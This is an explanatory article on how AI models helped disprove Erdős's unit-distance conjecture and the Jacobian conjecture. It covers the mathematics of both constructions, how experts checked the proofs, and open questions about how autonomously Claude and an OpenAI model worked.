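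AI systems had already solved some easier Erdős problems. People and AI systems solved roughly 50 of the 1,000 or so problems on Bloom's website in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. Several of the solutions were no harder than a challenging homework exercise. Bloom wrote his April list of ten problems partly to show that many of Erdős's questions are much deeper than that.

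An AI system wrote the prompt, which OpenAI published in full with the proof. It defines ν(n) and sets the task of proving or disproving that ν(n) is at most n^(1+C/log log n) for some constant C and all large n. This bound is slightly stronger than the claim that the exponent tends to 1, so it is slightly easier to disprove. The model's point sets disprove both versions. Under the prompt, partial progress, such as an improvement on the exponent 4/3, does not count, though OpenAI adds that such an improvement would be a major advance.

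The prompt doesn't hint at number fields or specify which answer experts expected. It describes a proof and a disproof in equal detail, which may have helped, since people had mostly looked for a proof.

The model's answer is a few pages long. OpenAI's staff began examining it only after an automated grading system, which also used AI, rated it correct with high confidence. They used AI to help check and rewrite it, then sent a draft to outside mathematicians. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. "One shot" means that the complete proof came in a single response, but OpenAI may have run the prompt more than once.

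In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that his former student Lijie Chen simply gave the problem to GPT. Aaronson identifies the model as GPT-5.5 Pro, but OpenAI, which is in a better position to know, says it was an internal model. Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI asked the mathematician Daniel Litt to check the proof, and Sébastien Bubeck told Gowers about it on a video call.

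After verifying the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem when given different amounts of computing time. It published the success rates in a chart in the announcement but stated none of them in the text. Such rates can show whether the first success was a rare accident, but they are weaker evidence of how far to trust the model on other problems. Melanie Matchett Wood, who wrote the companion paper with eight others, points out that readers can't learn from a single correct proof about all the times an AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI did not state in its announcement how many problems were in the collection or how many wrong answers the model produced for them.

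### Checking the proof

OpenAI had a reason to want outside confirmation. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then one of its vice presidents, claimed on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. But GPT-5 had only found solutions already in the literature, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts. Rivals such as Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis taunted the company.

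The mistake in October was about whether the solutions were new. Checking every step of a proof cannot reveal that somebody else published it decades ago. To check that, OpenAI needed people who knew the problem's history. Bloom, who maintains the catalogue of Erdős problems, and Alon, who had heard Erdős lecture on this one several times, helped write the companion paper.

Other authors knew the number theory. Litt was familiar with infinite class field towers and soon convinced himself that the proof was correct. Victor Wang thinks the checking went smoothly because the simplified argument takes only a few pages and requires no more than one or two semesters of graduate number theory. He suspects fewer people would have been willing to check the details of a longer proof. The paper's reference list records a visit to Bloom's website on 9 May, so the outside work had probably begun at least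 eleven days before the announcement.

OpenAI solicited the companion paper, as Scientific American notes, so the company had a say in who would judge its result. That matters less here than it would for an experiment, because anyone with the right training can read the proof. Besides approving the model's argument, Alon and colleagues proved the theorem again with a different tower and choice of primes, so Erdős's conjecture would still be false even if the model's own tower contained an undiscovered error.

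A stricter check uses a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a formally written proof. In *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, Morrison wrote the statement of the disproof in Lean, one such program, and left the proof for others to complete. On 12 June 2026, about three weeks after the announcement, the entry was still labeled "Not yet solved". It is unclear whether anyone has completed a formal proof since.

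### What the model tried

OpenAI published 125 pages of the model's chain of thought, the working text it wrote before its answer, but labels them a rewritten summary. The summary is weak evidence for how long the model spent on each idea or how many other ideas it tried, and its many expressions of doubt and surprise may come from the rewriting. The passages that Alon and colleagues quote from the chain of thought match the summary's wording, so their views of how the model worked may depend on it too.

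The model began with Erdős's grid as the benchmark to beat. It looked for loopholes, such as placing many copies of a good arrangement far apart. This lowers the exponent, because the copies add points without giving any point more neighbours. It then tried several other sources of unit vectors:

- **Hypercubes.** The subset sums of unit vectors, described above, give each point only log₂ n neighbours.
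- **Roots of unity.** The m solutions of z^m = 1 are evenly spaced around the unit circle. Adding them in different combinations gives a point set with m different unit steps. But at least about m/log log m of these steps are independent under addition, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of independent steps. Each point therefore has only slightly more than log n neighbours.
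- **Powers of (3 + 4i)/5.** The first m powers have the common denominator 5^m, so multiplying by it turns them into Gaussian integers of length 5^m. There are only 4(2m + 1) Gaussian integers of that length, and again the number of neighbours grows no faster than log n.

Erdős's grid gives each point n^(c/log log n) neighbours, which exceeds any fixed power of log n for large n, so all three were far too weak.

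On page 6 the model turned to number fields, because any finite set of points can be replaced by one that has the same pairs at distance 1 and whose coordinates are roots of polynomials. The number fields containing these coordinates might have enormous degree, which the model's output identified as a possible source of counterexamples.

Two pages later, the model reached the central idea but dismissed it. If one fixed prime splits completely in fields of growing degree, the numbers of unit steps and points both grow exponentially with the degree. For the prime 2, a rough count gave about n² unit distances, which the known upper bound n^(4/3) rules out. The model concluded that the count must have left out something that would lower it substantially. On page 9 it considered towers with bounded root discriminant and a fixed split prime, which is close to the final construction, but predicted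 that they would do no better than Erdős's grid.

Between pages 13 and 36, the model kept returning to a different idea, using units. A unit is an integer of a number field whose inverse is also an integer of the field. A unit with absolute value 1 would give a step of length 1 with no denominator. In a CM field, the only such units are roots of unity, which the model had already rejected, so it looked at fields with only one pair of complex embeddings. These fields can have many independent units with absolute value 1 in that pair. But the model could not show that enough of them were small in the other embeddings, and steps by large units would leave the bounded region that keeps the point set finite.

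The model also tried to prove the conjecture. It looked at closed paths made of unit steps, at the rigidity of frameworks whose bars all have length 1, and at known methods for counting points on circles. None of these gave an exponent below 4/3.

The successful route starts on page 39, where the model went back to CM fields and allowed denominators, to get unit steps by dividing numbers by their conjugates. It then supposed "optimistically" that some fixed prime splits completely in CM fields of unlimited degree, into prime ideals that each consist of the multiples of one number. It noticed that this need not contradict the known upper bound, because the rough exponent 1 + log 2/log p, though a fixed amount above 1, is below 4/3 for any prime p larger than 8. Class field towers, which had first come up on page 15 in connection with units, were now the obvious place to look for such fields.

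Several obstacles remained. Most of the ideals do not consist of the multiples of one number, and for a while the model treated only the few that do as usable. By page 50 it had solved this by fixing one ideal in the most common class and dividing the others in that class by it. Towers over fields such as Q(√−5) may also contain fields that are not CM, so the model switched to totally real towers and added i at the end.

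The model also had trouble with the order of its choices. When it fixed the split primes first, it needed a starting field in which they split, and the discriminant of such a field was so large that the loss from the class number could exceed the gain from the primes. It solved this by choosing the field before the primes. The primes may then be enormous, but that only brings the exponent closer to 1. On page 60 the gain finally exceeds the loss, because the number of split primes can grow like the square of the number of generators. On page 119 the model switches to 3-power towers, which the final answer uses.

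If the summary is faithful, the model had most of the pieces of the construction within the first ten pages but rejected them because a rough calculation gave an impossible result. It made its later progress by working out which part of that calculation was wrong.

### What the model built on

The construction generalises Erdős's own grid, and Alon and colleagues trace in detail the precedents for much of the rest. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used the pigeonhole principle on ideals from small split primes to bound part of the class group, following an idea they shared with Michel and Soundararajan. They needed only one number from two ideals in the same class, and the precise size of its denominator mattered. The unit distance proof needs exponentially many such numbers, but their denominators can be any size that does not depend on the field.

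The infinite towers with split primes also came from earlier work, by Golod and Shafarevich and by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Mathematicians had also used lattices from towers before. Hendrik Lenstra built error-correcting codes from class field towers in 1986, and a year later Litsyn and Tsfasman used such towers to pack spheres in high-dimensional spaces. Those problems involve high dimensions, so a lattice of growing dimension is a natural tool. Letting the degree of the field grow was a new idea for the unit distance problem, which is about the plane.

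The model drew on at least some of this literature in its reasoning. OpenAI's summary of its chain of thought mentions results of Hajir and Maire several times. The final answer refers only to a standard form of the Golod–Shafarevich argument, and the credit to Hajir and Maire appears in the explanations that people edited afterwards.

People quickly improved the proof. Sawin suggested using a single split prime and raised the exponent above 1.014. ChatGPT played a small part at this stage, helping Alon and colleagues find a convenient reference for their bound on the class number.

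### Why people had missed it

In the companion paper, Bloom lists four conditions that a human discoverer would have had to meet: spending a lot of time on the problem, seriously trying to disprove the conjecture, believing that other number fields were worth exploring, and knowing enough class field theory to see that existing results supply the towers. The model met all four. Bloom attributes its success to a combination of great patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

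The third condition was so hard to meet because, as Sawin observed, any fixed field gives only Erdős's bound. Even a careful comparison of fixed fields doesn't suggest that some are better than others. The finer terms in the count depend on the zeros of each field's zeta function, which encodes how its prime ideals are distributed. Each zero improves the count for some sizes of point set and worsens it for others.

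Tsimerman's failed attempt fits this explanation. At Boris Alexeev's suggestion, he had looked for a counterexample in a varying family of number fields, but he kept their degree bounded. It occurred to him to let the degree grow, but he found this daunting because one has to settle the size of the primes, the size of the window and the amount of splitting together, and such attempts often fail after a lot of work. He thinks AI systems may have an advantage here because they can keep going longer without getting overwhelmed.

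Litt thinks researchers likely missed the solution because they had fixed on a wrong belief about the answer, and because it needed ideas from a field that most of them did not know. He finds this uncomfortable, because it suggests that specialisation has kept mathematicians from finding some good results. His co-authors are evidence for the second cause. Shankar and Wood, both number theorists, had not heard of the problem before they saw OpenAI's solution, and Litt himself knew little more than the statement. Most people with the right tools were not working on it. Litt contrasts this with AI systems, which go through whole lists of problems and so attend to many questions that no specialist would have looked at.

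Wood goes further. She believes that if the same experts had looked for a counterexample a month earlier, for as long as they later spent on the model's proof, they would have found one. Nobody can test this, and it assumes they would have agreed to look, which Wood herself says they had no particular reason to do.

### How original was it?

Gowers at first misunderstood Bubeck and thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof. A proof seemed to require a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and eventually getting lucky, though he does not claim that this is how it happened.

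To make the comparison more precise, Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. His first hint here would be to look for a counterexample. In principle this only picks one of two options, but it is more informative to someone who, like Gowers, had never considered that the conjecture might be false. The second hint would be to generalise the best known construction. The third, supplied by Sawin, would be to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the prime ideals small. An expert might need more hints after that, but Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and much shorter than the list for Guth and Katz's proof about distinct distances.

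Gowers calls this speculation. It is a useful way to think about the result, but the length of the hints measures only part of the difficulty. By page 9 of the summary, the model had something close to the third hint and still did not treat it as promising. Even though the series of hints is short, Gowers would have recommended the proof without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals.

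Shankar rates the model's originality highest. He calls the proof very "human" and extremely ingenious, and he concludes that current models can have original ideas and carry them through. He distinguishes two changes to Erdős's method. The first, fixing the primes and varying the field, is familiar in arithmetic statistics, the branch of number theory that counts fields with given properties. The second, using a tower of fields whose degree grows, is much less common, especially for a problem in a fixed dimension. Shankar notes that the model tries to build a counterexample in most of its chain of thought. He takes this as a sign of some mixture of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a preference for constructions. The summary cannot show which of these mattered most.

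Bloom was less surprised when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and even less surprised when he saw what kind of counterexample it was. In hindsight, he considers it a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of the grid. Litt found the solution clever and, like Bloom, natural. He compares it with Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, two short arguments that settled well-known problems. It is the first result an AI has produced autonomously that he finds exciting for its own sake.

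*AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem*, a column published by the Mathematical Association of America, gives a cooler assessment. It says that the model worked with known ideas, and that its contribution was to assume Erdős was wrong and keep applying those ideas until one succeeded. The ideas were indeed known, but the model did not simply assume that Erdős was wrong, since it spent part of its effort trying to prove him right. Effort alone also does not explain the result, because somebody had to see that a fixed prime and a growing degree would work together in the plane, and nobody had in eighty years. The column adds that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity.

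### Did the model work autonomously?

OpenAI says in its announcement that AI solved the problem "autonomously", and in its proof paper that the process was completely automated. The evidence supports this for the step from the prompt to the answer. The prompt contains no mathematical hint, OpenAI reproduces the answer word for word, and Bloom considers the model's original proof completely valid. The claim that nobody intervened in between rests on OpenAI's word. It is plausible, because no one is known to have had the key idea beforehand, so it is hard to see what a person could have told the model.

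The word fits the rest of the episode less well. People decided to test the model on Erdős's problems, which gave it a precise question that experts already considered important. They also set up the system that picked out this answer as worth reading, although the grading was automatic. OpenAI waited until mathematicians had read the proof before announcing the result, rather than relying on the AI grader's confidence.

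Gowers's description is narrower and more accurate. He says that after people had trained the model and given it a famous open problem, it solved the problem without human intervention.

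## Why does the three-variable map disprove the Jacobian conjecture?

Alpöge's map sends a point (x, y, z) to the point F(x, y, z) = (F₁, F₂, F₃), where

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map F disproves the conjecture because its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere and yet it sends different points to the same point. Anyone with school algebra and a little calculus can check both facts by hand. Both can be true because F encodes an operation on cubic equations. A point (x, y, z) corresponds to a cubic with one of its roots marked, and F sends it to the same cubic without the mark. A typical cubic has three roots, so three points go to the same place.

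### Three points with one image

At the first point, (0, 0, −1/4), x and y are both 0, so F₁ = z = −1/4. Every term of F₂ and F₃ contains x or y, so F₂ and F₃ are both 0. The image is (−1/4, 0, 0).

At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. Then

F₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4,

F₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0,

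F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Changing the signs of x and y in (1, −3/2, 13/2) gives the third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2). This leaves F₁ unchanged and reverses the signs of F₂ and F₃, which are both 0 here. So all three points map to (−1/4, 0, 0).

All the coordinates are rational, so the map also fails to be one-to-one on real space. John D. Cook points out in his post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* that F therefore has no inverse, polynomial or otherwise.

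The factorization of F's third component, F₃ = x(2 − 3xy − x²z), gives a quicker proof that F has no polynomial inverse and leads to many more collisions. If F had a polynomial inverse G, substituting G into F₃ would give a single coordinate. A coordinate is not a product of two nonconstant polynomials, so F₃ could not be such a product either. Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, credits this observation to his former student Stefan Maubach.

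The factorisation also shows where to look for collisions. F₃ is zero on the plane x = 0 and on the surface 2 − 3xy − x²z = 0. On the plane, F(0, y, z) = (z + 4y², y, 0), which takes every value with third coordinate 0 exactly once. Points on the surface also have images with third coordinate 0, so each must share its image with a point on the plane. For example, F sends both (1, 0, 2) on the surface and (0, 6, −142) on the plane to (2, 6, 0).

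### Why the determinant is −2

The components have degrees 7, 6 and 4, so the determinant could have been a polynomial of degree 14 with 679 nonconstant coefficients, but all of those coefficients are zero. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on What's new, Terence Tao says the construction looks like a massive miracle in this form. It looks much less miraculous after a change of coordinates.

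Put u = 1 + xy and w = u²z + y²(3u + 1). Since 4 + 3xy = 3u + 1, the first two components become

F₁ = uw and F₂ = y + 3xw.

For the third, write F₃ = x(5 − 3u) − x³z and multiply by u². Replacing u²z by w − y²(3u + 1), and x²y² by (u − 1)², gives

u²F₃ = x[u²(5 − 3u) + (u − 1)²(3u + 1)] − x³w = x(1 + u) − x³w,

because everything in the square bracket cancels except 1 + u.

Now suppose u is not 0, and let r = x/u. Dividing u = 1 + xy by u gives 1/u = 1 − ry. Write a for F₁, so that xw = ra. The three components are then

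F₁ = a,

F₂ = y + 3ra,

F₃ = 2r − r²y − r³a.

So F consists of two steps, one from (x, y, z) to (r, y, a) and one from (r, y, a) to (F₁, F₂, F₃). By the chain rule, its determinant is the product of the determinants of the steps.

The first step leaves y unchanged, and r does not involve z, so the step's determinant is the product of two derivatives. The derivative of r = x/(1 + xy) with respect to x is 1/u², and the derivative of a with respect to z is u³, so the determinant is u.

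For the second step, the rows of partial derivatives with respect to r, y and a are

(0, 0, 1),

(3a, 1, 3r),

(2 − 2ry − 3r²a, −r², −r³).

The determinant is 3a·(−r²) − (2 − 2ry − 3r²a) = −2(1 − ry), which is −2/u. Multiplying by the u from the first step gives −2.

This calculation requires u ≠ 0. But the determinant is a polynomial in x, y and z, so it is continuous, and every point with u = 0 has points with u ≠ 0 arbitrarily close to it. The determinant is therefore −2 where u = 0 too.

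Some statements of the conjecture require a determinant of exactly 1. Multiplying F₁ by −1/2 makes the determinant 1, and the three points then all map to (1/8, 0, 0). In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked both versions with the proof assistant Isabelle.

### The cubic behind the map

Which points does F send to a given target (a, b, c)? The set of all of them is the fibre of F over the target. The formulas above turn the question into a cubic equation. From F₂ = b we get y = b − 3ra, and substituting this into F₃ = c gives

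2ar³ − br² + 2r − c = 0.

Call the left side P(r). Its coefficients depend only on the target, so every point of the fibre with u ≠ 0 gives a root of the same cubic. The same substitution in 1/u = 1 − ry gives

1/u = 1 − br + 3ar² = P′(r)/2,

where P′ is the derivative of P. Since 1/u is never 0, neither is P′(r), which means that r is a simple root. (At a repeated root a polynomial and its derivative are both 0.)

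We can also go backwards. Given a target and a simple root r of its cubic, the preimage is

- u = 2/P′(r) and x = ru,
- y = b − 3ar,
- z = (w − y²(3u + 1))/u², with w = a/u.

Substituting these into F returns (a, b, c), where the third coordinate equals c because r is a root. Each simple root therefore gives exactly one preimage.

For the target (−1/4, 0, 0), the cubic is −r³/2 + 2r = −r(r − 2)(r + 2)/2, so its roots are 0, 2 and −2. The derivative is 2 − 3r²/2, and the recipe recovers the three points:

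| Root r | P′(r) | u | Preimage (x, y, z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | (0, 0, −1/4) |
| 2 | −4 | −1/2 | (−1, 3/2, 13/2) |
| −2 | −4 | −1/2 | (1, −3/2, 13/2) |

*Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* contains the same cubic, written in terms of 1/r. It proves that the points (x, y, z) correspond exactly, through polynomial formulas, to the cubics of this shape with a marked simple root.

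### When u is zero

For that correspondence to be exact, it must include the points with u = 0, where r = x/u makes no sense. At such a point xy = −1, and the components simplify to

F = (0, −2y, 5x − x³z).

So the target has a = 0 and b ≠ 0. Conversely, any target (0, b, c) with b ≠ 0 has exactly one preimage with u = 0. That preimage has y = −b/2 and x = 2/b, and the last component then determines z.

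When a = 0, the cubic loses its leading term and becomes −br² + 2r − c, which has at most two roots. The usual convention is to say that the missing root has gone to infinity. To make this precise, put s = 1/r and multiply the equation by s³, which gives

2a − bs + 2s² − cs³ = 0.

A root at r = ∞ is a root at s = 0, so it occurs when a = 0. It is simple when b ≠ 0. The targets with a = 0 and b ≠ 0 are exactly those with a preimage where u = 0, so the rule "one preimage for each simple root" always holds once we count infinity as a possible root.

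The rule gives the size of every fibre. If the three roots are different, the fibre has three points. If two coincide, only the third is simple, so the fibre has one point. If all three coincide, the fibre is empty. The cubic is never identically zero, because the coefficient of r is always 2.

Two roots coincide when the discriminant of the cubic is 0, that is, when

b² − b³c − 16a − 27a²c² + 18abc = 0.

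This equation describes a surface in the target space. Away from it every fibre has three points, so three is the typical number.

Some fibres of F are also empty. The cubic for the target (1/3, 2, 2/3) is (2/3)(r − 1)³, whose only root is triple, so F never takes this value. More generally, F misses the target (1/(3ρ²), 2/ρ, 2ρ/3) for every nonzero ρ, because its cubic has a triple root at ρ. These targets form a curve as ρ varies.

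### How can a map be invertible near every point but not overall?

The Jacobian determinant of F is never 0, so F is one-to-one near every point. Two preimages therefore cannot merge as the target moves, because just before merging they would be two nearby points with the same image. The number of preimages can still change. When two roots of the cubic merge, the fibre drops from three points to one, and the other two points go off to infinity.

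Take the target (1 − ε², 4, 0), where ε is small but not 0. Its cubic has the roots 0, 1/(1 − ε) and 1/(1 + ε). As ε tends to 0, the last two both tend to 1. The recipe above gives the three preimages:

- (0, 4, −63 − ε²),
- (1/(2ε), 1 − 3ε, −6ε + 26ε²),
- (−1/(2ε), 1 + 3ε, 6ε + 26ε²).

For ε = 0.01, the target is (0.9999, 4, 0), and the merging roots are about 0.02 apart. The corresponding preimages, (50, 0.97, −0.0574) and (−50, 1.03, 0.0626), are about 100 apart. For ε = 0.0001, they would be 10,000 apart. As ε approaches 0, the two points go to infinity in opposite directions, and at ε = 0 the target (1, 4, 0) has a single preimage, (0, 4, −63).

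This always happens when two finite roots merge, because u = 2/P′(r) and P′(r) is 0 at a double root. As the roots approach each other, u grows without limit. The same is true of x = ru, because P′(0) is always 2 and a double root therefore can't be 0.

Roots that merge at infinity have the same effect. For any t ≠ 0, the map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/(4t²)), (t, −3/(2t), 13/(2t²)) and (−t, 3/(2t), 13/(2t²)) to (−1/(4t²), 0, 0). Setting t = 1 gives the original collision. As t grows, the target approaches the origin and the last two points go off to infinity, so the origin has only itself as a preimage.

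The example with ε also shows why the local inverses don't fit together into one inverse. Suppose ε is complex and moves through half a circle around 0, from ε to −ε. The target depends only on ε², so it goes once around (1, 4, 0) and returns to where it started. But the preimage that began at x = 1/(2ε) ends at x = −1/(2ε), where another preimage began, so following a local inverse around this loop turns it into a different one. *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* shows that loops of this kind can rearrange the three preimages in all six possible ways.

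A counterexample could only have worked if preimages escaped to infinity, as Gao explains using the theory of coverings. Suppose F has a constant nonzero determinant and sends two different points p and q to the same point. F turns any path from p to q into a loop in the target space, and since that space has no holes, we can shrink the loop to a point. If no preimages escaped to infinity, we could deform the path along with the loop, keeping its ends at p and q, until F was constant on it. That is impossible, because F is one-to-one near every point. The conjecture's assumption about the determinant covers only finite points, not what happens at infinity.

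### Why the construction needed more than marked roots

Maps that are invertible near every point but not overall are easy to find if the starting space can have points missing. For example, the map z ↦ z² on the complex numbers without 0 is one-to-one near every point, yet it sends z and −z to the same number. We have to remove 0 because the two preimages merge there, so the map isn't one-to-one near it. In three variables, the Jacobian conjecture excludes such examples because it only covers maps defined on all of C³, the space of triples of complex numbers.

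Marking a simple root of a cubic is a version of the same trick, since it removes the cases where the marked root coincides with another. The hard part is to make what remains a copy of C³. The most obvious attempt is to use all cubics P with leading coefficient 1 and a marked simple root ρ. This fails because P′(ρ) is a nonconstant polynomial in ρ and the coefficients of P that is never 0, whereas every nonconstant polynomial on C³ is 0 somewhere.

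Alpöge's map fixes the coefficient of r instead of the leading coefficient, which allows roots at infinity. The corresponding quantity, u, can be 0, so the objection no longer applies. But this alone doesn't prove that the space is C³.

Tao's post on What's new gives a proof in terms of multiplying polynomials. It starts with a linear polynomial and a quadratic one and sends the pair to their product. In the notation used here, the linear factor is ur − x, with r now a variable, and the multiplication reads

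(ur − x)(2wr² − (y + 3xy² + xuz)r + 2 − 3xy − x²z) = 2ar³ − br² + 2r − c.

A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors, and any one of them can be ur − x, with the other two multiplied together to form the quadratic factor. So three pairs of factors have the same product. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move slightly, and the root of the chosen linear factor can still be identified because it was separate from the other two. Multiplication is therefore one-to-one near each of these pairs, even though all three give the same cubic.

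Doubling the linear factor and halving the quadratic gives the same product, so the scale has to be fixed. Tao fixes it with the resultant, a number computed from the coefficients that is 0 exactly when the two factors share a root. For the linear factor ur − x and the quadratic q₂r² + q₁r + q₀, the resultant is q₂x² + q₁xu + q₀u². In Alpöge's map, the resultant is always 2.

The two factors have five coefficients between them, and they satisfy two equations:

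uq₀ − xq₁ = 2 (the coefficient of r in the product),

q₂x² + q₁xu + q₀u² = 2 (the resultant).

That leaves three dimensions. If x ≠ 0, we can choose u and q₀ freely, and the equations determine the rest:

q₁ = (uq₀ − 2)/x and q₂ = 2(1 + u − u²q₀)/x².

If x = 0, the equations become uq₀ = 2 and u²q₀ = 2, so u = 1 and q₀ = 2, while q₁ and q₂ are free. So every value of x has a plane of solutions, as in C³. Tao calls it a key miracle that there is only one solution for u and q₀ when x = 0, since a pair of equations like this could have several.

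The remaining step is to fit the planes together without dividing by 0. Since u must be 1 when x = 0, we set u = 1 + xy. The formula for q₂ then requires 1 + u − u²q₀ to be divisible by x², so q₀ must begin with 2 − 3xy. The rest of q₀ is a multiple of x², and calling it −x²z gives q₀ = 2 − 3xy − x²z. Multiplying by x gives F₃, whose coefficients 2 and −3 therefore come from requiring the divisions to be exact.

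Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric reason why this works. In *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line whose complement is affine*, Van Dobben de Bruyn (2026) describes the map without coordinates, as combining one point and an unordered pair of points into an unordered triple, where each point is a complex number or infinity. One then has to fix some combination of the cubic's coefficients, and he gives a criterion for which combinations leave a copy of C³.

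The space is C³ exactly when the combination's value on the perfect cubes (r − ρ)³, as a function of ρ, has a double zero but not a triple one. For the coefficient of r, the value is 3ρ², which has a double zero at ρ = 0. The leading coefficient fails because its value counts as having a triple zero at ρ = ∞. A combination whose value has three different zeros also fails. By this criterion, Alpöge's choice is essentially the only one of its kind that works.

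Van Dobben de Bruyn credits the first geometric explanation to Andy Jiang, who also used AI to find it and posted it in a comment on X one day after the announcement. Explanations by Daniel Litt, David Speyer, Tao and Jake Levinson followed within days.

Speyer's version, which Gao develops further, replaces the roots of a cubic by tangent lines. Through a point outside a parabola there are two tangents to it, and they merge into one when the point reaches the parabola. For Alpöge's map the curve is (4t − 3t², t² − t³), which has three tangents through a typical point of the complex plane of pairs (X, Y). If c ≠ 0, substituting r = c/t turns the cubic into

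t³ − 2t² + bct − 2ac² = 0,

and this is exactly the condition for the tangent at parameter t to pass through the point (bc, ac²). A preimage of (a, b, c) thus amounts to a choice of one tangent through that point. When the point moves onto the curve, two tangents merge and their preimages escape. At the curve's sharp tip, where t = 2/3, all three tangents merge, and the fibre is empty.

Van den Essen took a more elementary route and asked how one could have found the map without AI or geometry. He started with x + x²y + x³z as the third component because it factors, which rules out a polynomial inverse. He then looked for two more components of degree 1 in z, always trying the simplest option. Requiring the determinant to be constant led him to u = 1 + λxy and then to the equation 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0, whose only solution is λ = −2/3. The result is Alpöge's map with its coordinates rescaled.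 Van den Essen already knew Alpöge's formula when he chose his starting point, so his derivation shows that the search could have been short for someone who knew which form to try.

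## What did Claude do on the Jacobian conjecture, and what did people do?

Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, asked about the Jacobian conjecture, and Levent Alpöge gave the problem to Claude Fable 5. The model's work led to the map that disproves the conjecture. Very little else about the search is public. Alpöge released only a formula and a line of thanks, while for the unit distance problem OpenAI released the prompt, the model's answer and a long summary of its reasoning.

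### What Alpöge and Anthropic have said

The main first-hand source is Alpöge's post on X, which Smithsonian Magazine reproduces. He wrote that the conjecture was false, thanked Mathew for asking about it and "my other close friend fable for working during the world ...", and then gave the formula. He did not say exactly what Mathew asked, what he himself typed, or how long the model ran. Claude was running during the match, but it may have started before it or finished after it.

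Some retellings add details that are not in the post. According to IBM's *AI cracked the conjecture. Humans called the play*, Alpöge was watching the World Cup when he posted. Li Jia, in *Fable“证伪”雅可比猜想* (2026) for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, says Mathew raised the question during the final. But Alpöge mentioned the match only in connection with Claude.

In later replies on X, he said that two related conjectures might also be disproved, and that he had announced this one first because it was better known, Li reports. He also wrote that he was still analysing the counterexample and that a full write-up would follow, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. In September, van den Essen still cited only the July announcement as the source of the map.

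Journalists did not learn much more about how the search went. Roytburg (2026) interviewed Mathew for the Fortune article *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, but the remarks she printed are about what the result means for mathematics. Alpöge did not respond to Roytburg's request for comment.

Anthropic's account of the Jacobian disproof is a footnote in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published on 10 August and mainly about another result. An unreleased version of Claude had raised the proven share of zeros of the Riemann zeta function that obey the Riemann hypothesis, then still unproved, from 41.6% to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and then mostly sent messages like "keep going" and "believe in yourself". In the footnote, Anthropic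 says that a prompt "including similar encouragement" helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture.

The word "including" suggests that the prompt contained more than encouragement. The rest could be anything from a bare statement of the problem to a detailed mathematical plan. Anthropic did not reproduce the prompt or name its writer.

The encouragement may have mattered more than it sounds. In the Riemann case, Anthropic thinks encouragement helped Claude get past an initial doubt that it could make progress, which it may have learned from training text about how hard open problems are. If the same happened in July, part of the human contribution was getting the model to make a serious attempt.

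Anthropic gives many more details about the Riemann work. Claude's first 650 ideas all failed. On the second attempt, it coordinated about 60 subagents, which are separate instances of the model working on parts of the task, for a day and a half. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, the word fragments in which models write. These numbers don't apply to the July work on the Jacobian conjecture, which involved a different model and a different problem. The running time, number of tokens and cost of that work are all unknown.

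### What is still unknown

Nobody has said whether Alpöge told Claude to look for a counterexample or left the direction open. For the unit distance problem, Gowers counted "look for a counterexample" as the first hint an expert would need. That hint would have helped less here, because several specialists had already suggested that the Jacobian conjecture might fail beyond two variables. Still, an instruction to look for a counterexample in three variables would have spared Claude a lot of fruitless work, including any attempt at a proof. Anthropic said the prompt helped Claude "disprove" the conjecture, but that describes the result, and the prompt itself may have been more neutral.

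It is also unclear whether Claude used computer algebra, software that manipulates formulas exactly, though it would have been an obvious tool. In the Riemann work, Claude's subagents wrote hundreds of Python scripts, so Anthropic's staff do run the model with access to such software. But a capable model can also multiply out polynomials of this size in its working text.

The third gap is who first realised that the map was a counterexample. Claude may have computed the determinant, found the colliding points and reported a disproof, or it may have produced a list of candidates, one of which Alpöge recognised as a counterexample. The post is compatible with both accounts, though the division of labour would be quite different.

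Publishing the conversation would settle most of this. In a forum discussion under a post by j2kun, a commenter called pred_ complained that Alpöge and Mathew had posted a joking tweet instead of sharing the conversation, and argued that mathematicians should make it normal to be fully open about such results. Asking the model can't replace the published conversation. The Next Web reports that when a user, Guy Tamam, showed Fable the result, it replied that the "fable" in the credits was the same kind of model in a different conversation, which it didn't remember.

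### An autonomous search or a guided one?

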